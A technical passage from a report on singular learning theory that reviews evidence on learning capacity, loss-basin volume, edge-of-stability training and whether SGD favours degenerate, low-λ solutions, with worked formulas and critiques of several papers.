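One can also measure an effective dimension from the way test loss falls as the training set grows. LaMont and Wiggins defined this quantity, the learning capacity, in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017), by analogy with the heat capacity of a physical system. If U(n) is the expected loss on a new example, the capacity is

C(n) = −n² dU/dn.

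When the loss follows Watanabe's formula, U(n) = L(w*) + λ/n and C(n) = λ for every n. Otherwise the capacity changes with n. For a quadratic loss with curvatures h_i, a Gaussian prior of precision α and no sampling noise, it is

C(n) = ½ Σ (nh_i/(nh_i + α))².

This is the formula for the LLC estimate in a quadratic basin, except that each fraction is squared. The capacity therefore rises as more data constrain more directions.

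Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated C(n) for several kinds of network. For each of roughly 15 sample sizes, they trained 100 networks on different subsets of the data and averaged the networks' losses on held-out examples. They then fitted a curve to these averages and calculated the capacity from its slope. The table gives their estimates at the largest sample size, 50,000 images for the image tasks and two million tokens of text for WikiText-2.

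| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, odd or even | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet | MNIST, odd or even | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

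The capacity was less than 2% of the number of weights in every case. It also depended on the data. For one fully connected network, it fell from 1,117 to 70 as Chen and colleagues reduced the effective dimension of the artificial inputs.

For most networks, the capacity levelled off at both small and large n, with a rise in between. The exceptions were AllCNN and the LSTM, which showed no plateau at large n. The learning coefficient predicts a plateau at large n, but the fitting method partly builds it in, because Chen and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve, which always levels off. They report that polynomial fits gave similar results, but they also constrained those fits so that the capacity could never fall. A separate method based on SGLD gave much higher values and no plateau on CIFAR-10 at large n.

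Chen and colleagues' estimate also differs from λ because they averaged the losses of individual trained networks, whereas the λ/n theorem concerns the loss of averaged predictions. Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, the plateau would therefore be at λ + ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. They describe their method as an effective way to calculate λ, but it works better as evidence that the number of constrained directions depends on n.

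They also compared the capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to 1/n. As n varied, the two had a rank correlation of 0.99 for the fully connected network, but only 0.2 for LeNet, which was not statistically significant. The 0.99 correlation is what we would expect if small curvatures cross the threshold one after another, so an effective dimension that rises with n doesn't have to come from higher-order degeneracy.

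A lower capacity did not always mean a lower test loss. At the largest sample sizes, Wide-ResNet and the LSTM had higher capacities but lower test losses than the networks they were compared with. The average rank correlation between capacity and test loss over all sample sizes was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2.

### Measuring volume at a fixed tolerance

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself instead of taking the limit. They want to compare networks that may be far from a minimum and are interested in the whole range of tolerances. They use the KL divergence from the trained network as the loss, usually with a cutoff of 0.01 nats, and weight the volume by the initialization distribution. Their method needs few samples, while an SGLD chain needs many passes through the data.

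Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by picking random directions and searching along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. If the weighting is ignored, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d. Since d is large, a few directions with unusually large r account for nearly all of this average, and a random sample almost never includes them. They show that for an elongated ellipsoid, a typical sample therefore reflects the average curvature (the trace divided by d) rather than the determinant. They reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often.

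In a network with 4,810 parameters, choosing those directions with the full Hessian gave almost the same estimate as no correction. Using only the Hessian's diagonal gave a much larger and therefore more accurate estimate. The paper suggests that the flattest directions at the trained weights may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region. If so, the Hessian is a poor guide to the region's shape even at a tolerance of 0.01 nats.

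Their main test compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. They "poisoned" one by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both had low training loss, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended training with the smaller volume, with or without the correction. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged strongly. This supports a link between volume and generalization, but for only one pair of networks, and the uncorrected estimate behaves more like a trace than a volume.

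They also varied the cutoff, ε. For Pythia 31M, the estimated volume was roughly proportional to ε^(d/2), as for an ordinary quadratic basin. The classifiers gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. Taken at face value, these results mean that the two classifiers have the same exponent and their volumes differ only in the constant multiplying ε^(d/2). Pythia's volume is about 10^(−360 million), and the constant would account for about 330 million of those 360 million factors of ten, with ε measured in nats.

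However, the slope of d/2 is weak evidence about λ, because the method would also produce it at many degenerate minima. If the divergence has positive curvature in even one direction, it grows quadratically along a random direction, which almost certainly has some component in the curved one. The distance r is then proportional to √ε, and r^d to ε^(d/2), no matter how many other directions are flat. A smaller exponent would appear only along rare directions that the sample misses.

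Scherlis and Belrose attribute the slope to their use of KL divergence or to the Gaussian weighting. But the weighting should lower the slope, because a flat direction that the weighting cuts off contributes the same width at every tolerance. They propose calculating the volume more accurately by combining SGLD runs at a series of temperatures, which would measure both the exponent at each scale and its accumulated effect on the volume.

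Such a measurement would still have a minimum usable cutoff. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ nats, the poisoned network's estimated volume suddenly collapsed, which Scherlis and Belrose traced to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. Their method could not determine the volume below that cutoff, so it could not have tested the limit that defines λ, as the cutoff goes to zero.

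## Whether gradient training favours degenerate solutions

Volume determines how much posterior weight a Bayesian learner gives to a region, but practitioners train networks with gradient methods, which follow a path through parameter space. A large region matters in this case only if such paths tend to end there. Curvature affects the path directly, through the step size and the gradient noise. The evidence that the learning coefficient λ affects the path is weaker, and curvature can also explain much of that evidence.

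### The largest stable curvature

Take a single parameter with loss ½hw². The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w.

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190 each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w overshoots the minimum but still approaches it. At 210 the factor is −1.1 and w moves away. With many parameters the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a minimum is stable only if the top eigenvalue is below 2/η.

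*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found that training with the full data set often reaches this limit. The top eigenvalue rose to 2/η, then stayed there or just above. The training loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. The paper compares the step size to a constraint on curvature, so cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 relaxes the constraint from 200 to 300.

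According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the 2/η limit on the top eigenvalue needs a correction factor that depends on momentum and batch size, and researchers still disagree about what drives the eigenvalue up to the limit and holds it there. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorization and two-layer networks often end with a top eigenvalue well below 2/η.

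Curvature affects training through this limit, but the limit constrains only the top eigenvalue. A step size of 0.45 allows the quadratic basin with eigenvalues (2, 2) from the opening comparison and excludes the one with (0.1, 4.9), although the second has nearly three times the area. If training always ends with the top eigenvalue near 2/η, that eigenvalue mostly reflects the step size and can't be used to distinguish networks trained with the same step size.

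The step size limits how sharply curved a stable minimum can be, but it does not limit λ. Quadratic minima with curvatures of 1 and 100 both have λ = ½, but the first is stable for step sizes up to 2 and the second only up to 0.02. A fully degenerate minimum, which has zero curvature in every direction, like that of w⁴, is stable for any step size if training starts close enough to it. Large steps therefore exclude some non-degenerate minima but no fully degenerate ones, which could lower the average λ of trained networks. This would fit the ResNet18 experiments, where higher learning rates gave lower LLC estimates, even if training does not favour low λ itself.

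### Drift along a zero-loss valley

Curvature continues to affect training after the loss has reached its minimum. Suppose that a network with two weights computes ab, that the correct output is 1, and that each training label has fresh random noise of variance σ². Write z for the difference between the output and the noisy label. Gradient descent on ½z² changes a to a − ηzb and b to b − ηza. Squaring and subtracting gives exactly

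new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²z²)(a² − b²).

Without label noise, z is zero everywhere on the valley ab = 1 and the weights stop moving. With noise, z² averages about σ², and a² − b² shrinks towards zero, falling by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps for η = 0.01 and σ = 1. Starting at (3, 1/3), the curvature a² + b² drops from 9.1 to about 2 within 50,000 steps, while λ stays at ½.

For a general valley with quadratic walls, consider how far noise pushes the weights up the walls. With squared loss, label noise gives a gradient noise of variance σ²h along a direction of curvature h. Steep walls therefore receive more noise, but they also push back harder, and for small steps the two effects cancel. The weights end up with a variance of ησ²/2 in every curved direction, and the average excess loss is

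(ησ²/4) · trace(H).

Since this average is lower where the trace is lower, the gradient gradually moves the weights along the valley in that direction.

If the noise instead has the same variance v in every direction, the weights' variance is ηv/(2h), which is larger where the walls are shallower. The average force along the valley is then minus the gradient of

(ηv/4) · log(pseudo-determinant of H).

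The kind of noise determines whether training reduces the Hessian's trace or its determinant over the curved directions, and the two can conflict. If the curvatures in those directions are (1, 4) at one point of the valley and (2, 2.5) at another, label noise favours the second point, where the trace is lower (4.5 against 5), and uniform noise favours the first, where the determinant is lower (4 against 5).

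In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that gradient noise moves the weights systematically along the degenerate directions that certain symmetries create. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) describes a related 2022 theorem by Li and colleagues, which shows that SGD with small steps is biased towards points of a zero-loss valley where the walls have small curvature. This is the firmest proof of a bias towards flatness, but it assumes a smooth valley with quadratic walls, where λ is the same at every point and so cannot explain the bias.

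### Uniform noise and the learning coefficient

Larsson studies Langevin dynamics when the minima do not form a smooth valley. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent in continuous time with equal noise in every direction. As the steps become small, the weights stay close to the set of minima and move along it. He divides this set into pieces according to λ and m, and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each piece.

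The simplest case is K = x^(2k)y^(2l), whose minima form the two axes. If the weights start on the x-axis, y fluctuates quickly around zero while x changes slowly. Averaging over the fast fluctuations in y gives a force on x of

−(k/l)/x.

The force points towards the crossing and grows without limit as x approaches it. For K = x⁴y², with k = 2 and l = 1, λ is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the y-axis. The weights eventually reach the y-axis, which has the lower λ, and stay on it.

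When l = 1, the walls along the x-axis have curvature 2x⁴, and the pseudo-determinant rule also gives a force of −2/x in Larsson's units. In this case the Hessian along the valley determines the force, and λ shows where it leads. For K = x⁶y⁴, the Hessian is zero all along the x-axis, but the formula still gives a force of −1.5/x, so explaining the motion requires higher-order terms.

This is the clearest theoretical mechanism by which a training method could favour low λ, but Larsson doesn't prove that the actual process converges to his candidate. The theory also requires an analytic loss, and it uses the training loss on a fixed data set, whereas Watanabe's theorems concern the population loss. It doesn't cover noise proportional to the Hessian, which label noise produces.

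### Slow motion near degenerate points

Gradient descent slows down near degenerate points even without noise. Taking the step size to zero turns it into gradient flow, where time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. For K = w⁴ the flow is dw/dt = −4w³, so 1/w² grows at a constant rate of 8. After a long time

w ≈ (8t)^(−1/2) and K ≈ 1/(64t²).

Under gradient flow from w = 1, the loss K = w⁴ reaches 10⁻⁸ at t ≈ 1,250, whereas K = w² falls exponentially and reaches it at t ≈ 4.6. For K = w^(2k) with k > 1, the loss eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/(1 − 2λ)), where λ = 1/(2k). In one dimension, a lower λ therefore means slower convergence.

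Training also slows near degenerate points that are not minima, so this slowness is not a preference for good solutions. Near a saddle where the loss falls as −s⁴, moving from s = 0.01 to s = 1 also takes t ≈ 1,250, compared with 2.3 for −s². *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses such saddles to explain why SGD can be slow even when no barrier separates it from a lower loss. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) shows for a single parameter that SGD stays longer near a critical point when more derivatives vanish there, and that in a limited number of steps it can even stay at a local maximum. *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020) describes small tanh networks that remain near degenerate subspaces for a very long time during training.

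Gradient noise often shrinks at degenerate points too. Suppose a model computes w²x and the true output is zero apart from label noise. The gradient on each example is proportional to w, so both the average gradient and the noise vanish at w = 0. When w is small, noise multiplies it by a random factor close to 1. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, one step of each kind multiplies w by 0.99, so w tends to shrink even though the factor averages 1.

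*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies this effect in neural networks. It shows that gradient noise can attract training towards sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it has entered them, such as those where some hidden units are inactive or identical. These sets correspond to simpler subnetworks, which are often degenerate within the full network. But they attract the weights because the noise becomes small there, and λ need not determine how strong the attraction is.

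The effect also depends on the optimizer. Saghir and colleagues expected natural gradient descent to avoid degenerate regions because it takes large steps there, and it gave higher LLC estimates than SGD.

### Where SGD gets stuck

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested whether SGD moves to the most degenerate minimum in models with one or two weights. Each model multiplies the input x by a polynomial Q of the weights. The inputs and label noise came from standard normal distributions, and the true output was zero, so the excess loss is Q² up to a constant factor. They ran 1,000 to 10,000 SGD trajectories on each loss and compared the end points with the Bayesian posterior.

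The table gives λ, computed with this report's definition, for four of their losses. In the last two rows, u and v are the two weights.

| Excess loss | Starting region | Other minimum | λ at start | λ at other minimum | Curvature at start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | Near −w₀ | w₀ | ½ | ¼ | 32w₀⁴ | Escaped |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | Near −w₀ | w₀ | ¼ | 1/6 | 0 | Stayed |
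| (u² + v²)²u² | Near the line u = 0 | Origin | ½ | ⅓ | 2v⁴ | Moved towards origin |
| (u² + v²)²u⁴ | Near the line u = 0 | Origin | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | Stayed |

SGD moved to a more degenerate minimum only when the starting minimum had positive curvature. In the first row, with a learning rate of 0.01 and w₀ = 1.8, almost all trajectories crossed the barrier within 500 steps. Corlouer and Macé found that escape required w₀ above roughly 1.6 and a learning rate above roughly 0.007. They were surprised that curvature mattered more than the height of the barrier.

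A simple explanation is that SGD left the first minimum because it was too sharp, regardless of the value of λ at the other one. At a learning rate of 0.01, the stability limit is 200. The sharpness of the first minimum, 32w₀⁴, exceeds this limit when w₀ is above 1.58, close to the threshold they observed. This calculation uses their printed gradient formula. Their definition of the loss has an extra factor of ½, which would move the threshold to 1.88 before accounting for minibatch noise.

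In the third row, minibatch noise pushes u away from zero, and the gradient then pulls v towards the origin. This is the drift that label noise causes, since the curvature 2v⁴ falls as v approaches zero. The trajectories slowed down near the origin and hadn't reached it after 5,000 steps.

In the fourth row, both the gradient and the noise vanish on the line u = 0, so SGD doesn't move the weights along it. λ is ¼ everywhere on this line, and only the multiplicity changes, from 1 elsewhere on the line to 2 at the origin. The posterior therefore concentrates at the origin only logarithmically in n. Corlouer and Macé present this row as a case where SGD disagrees with the posterior. The second row is better evidence against the idea that SGD always moves toward lower λ, because λ does differ in that row and no trajectory crossed the barrier.

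Corlouer and Macé show that, for models that are linear in the data, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian near such minima. This explains the contrast with Larsson's theory, which predicts that uniform noise would move the weights to the origin in the fourth row. Corlouer and Macé acknowledge that their models are very different from real networks, where training often stops near saddles rather than minima.

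### Whether SGD samples from the posterior

SGD would favour regions with low λ if it ended in each region with roughly that region's posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis tested a version of this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with that function's posterior probability, and reported a strong correlation.

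Their comparison is about functions, so it can't show which of the many parameter settings that implement a function SGD prefers. At a finite sample size, a function's posterior probability also depends on the total prior volume of those settings, and both curvature and λ affect that volume. Even a perfect match would therefore support only the general claim that SGD favours larger volumes, and it would not extend the λ/n theorem to a single network.

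Other researchers describe the correspondence between gradient training and Bayesian learning more cautiously. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls it a hypothesis rather than a theorem. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that an analogy with Bayesian learning guided its division of training into stages, and that the two processes differ in many ways. An earlier mathematical argument by Mandt and colleagues requires quadratic minima.

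Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the argument to degenerate minima. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss regions are the pores and λ is their fractal dimension. In ordinary diffusion the distance travelled grows as t^(1/2). In their model it grows as

t^(d_s/(2λ)),

where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how fast SGD spreads through the region it can reach. They then derive a diffusion coefficient

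D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length over which one averages the motion. Within a region where D is constant, the long-run density of SGD is proportional to exp(−L_n(w)/D), if one sets their friction constant to 1.

The claimed link to the posterior comes from raising this density to the power nD, which gives the likelihood, exp(−nL_n(w)), and then multiplying by the prior to get the posterior. SGD therefore samples from the posterior at a different temperature, and λ affects only that temperature. But the algebra works for any constant D, so the result does not depend on λ being the right quantity to put in the formula.

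The assumption that D is a single number is also doubtful. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian and argue that it becomes nearly the same in all directions when the learning rate is small and the batch is large. Their proof shows that the difference from uniform noise goes to zero, but the noise itself goes to zero at the same rate, so the relative differences between directions remain. These differences kept SGD stuck in Corlouer and Macé's examples.

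Their experiments support the diffusion picture better than the role of λ. They measured how far the weights moved in small language models and image classifiers, and the power law fitted the distances well (r² of at least 0.98). However, they obtained d_s by fitting the slope d_s/(2λ) and multiplying it by twice the LLC estimate, so doubling every LLC estimate would double d_s and leave the fit unchanged. Similarly, the prediction that d_s is at most λ is equivalent to the fitted exponent being at most ½. For ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004, so the distance grew by only about 3% between the first step and the 2,000th.

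A more informative result, which does not depend on the fitted d_s, is that the average LLC estimate correlated strongly with the distance travelled in MNIST networks trained with SGD. The correlation did not hold for Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. Averaged over training settings, the Adam networks had a lower LLC estimate than the SGD networks (3.1 against 12.5) but lower test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%).

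One experiment tested the link to the posterior by training a small ReLU network from 500 random starting points on 512 examples of a two-class problem. It grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and a Langevin sampler ended in each. The two distributions differed at first, but after the temperature was adjusted they were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

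This agreement is weaker than it looks because ξ, which sets the temperature, was chosen to make the theory fit the SGD distribution as well as possible. The Langevin sampler was also started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC estimates, so it did not sample the posterior independently. The abstract of the 2026 conference version restricts the claim to plain SGD and to a steady state "if it exists".

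### Changing λ through the data

Wang and Murfet provide stronger evidence because they intervened on the training data instead of looking for correlations. They trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training set left out incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network can classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because only a network that counts would accept them.

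If both solutions have the same training loss, the free-energy formula predicts that the posterior favours the one with lower λ when n is large. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the LLC estimate at each solution. They picked two kinds of example that affected the two estimates very differently, then generated more of each kind to replace some of the incorrectly nested examples in the training set. Both rules classify all the new examples correctly.

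The first kind are "almost nested" sequences, which would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding these sequences raised the LLC estimate for networks that check nesting and barely changed it for networks that count. The second kind are "almost equal" sequences, whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two. Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the estimate for networks that count. Instead the estimate fell for all the networks, most of all for those that check nesting. In both cases, the difference between the two solutions' estimates changed in the intended direction.

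They then trained 100 new networks on each data set.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" sequences | More networks that count | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" sequences | More networks that check nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, all 100 networks learned to count. These results show that LLC estimates can help predict which of two equally accurate solutions SGD will learn, and that changing the data can change the outcome. They support the posterior analogy better than the toy models or the diffusion experiments do.

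It is still unclear whether λ caused the change. Wang and Murfet didn't report the Hessian, and their sampler used nβ = 100 with a restraint of γ = 500. At these settings, a quadratic direction contributes half its full value at a curvature of 5, so the estimate may largely follow the Hessian trace. If it does, the trace could have predicted the same outcome.

The new examples could also have changed which rule SGD learns first. An "almost equal" sequence tends to have too many closing parentheses early, which is easy to detect by checking the nesting. A network that counts has to detect a difference of only two. In an "almost nested" sequence, the nesting fails only at the end. An explanation based on learning speed would predict the same two shifts without posterior volume. Measuring the trace at both solutions and tracking which rule appears first during training would help distinguish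 these explanations.
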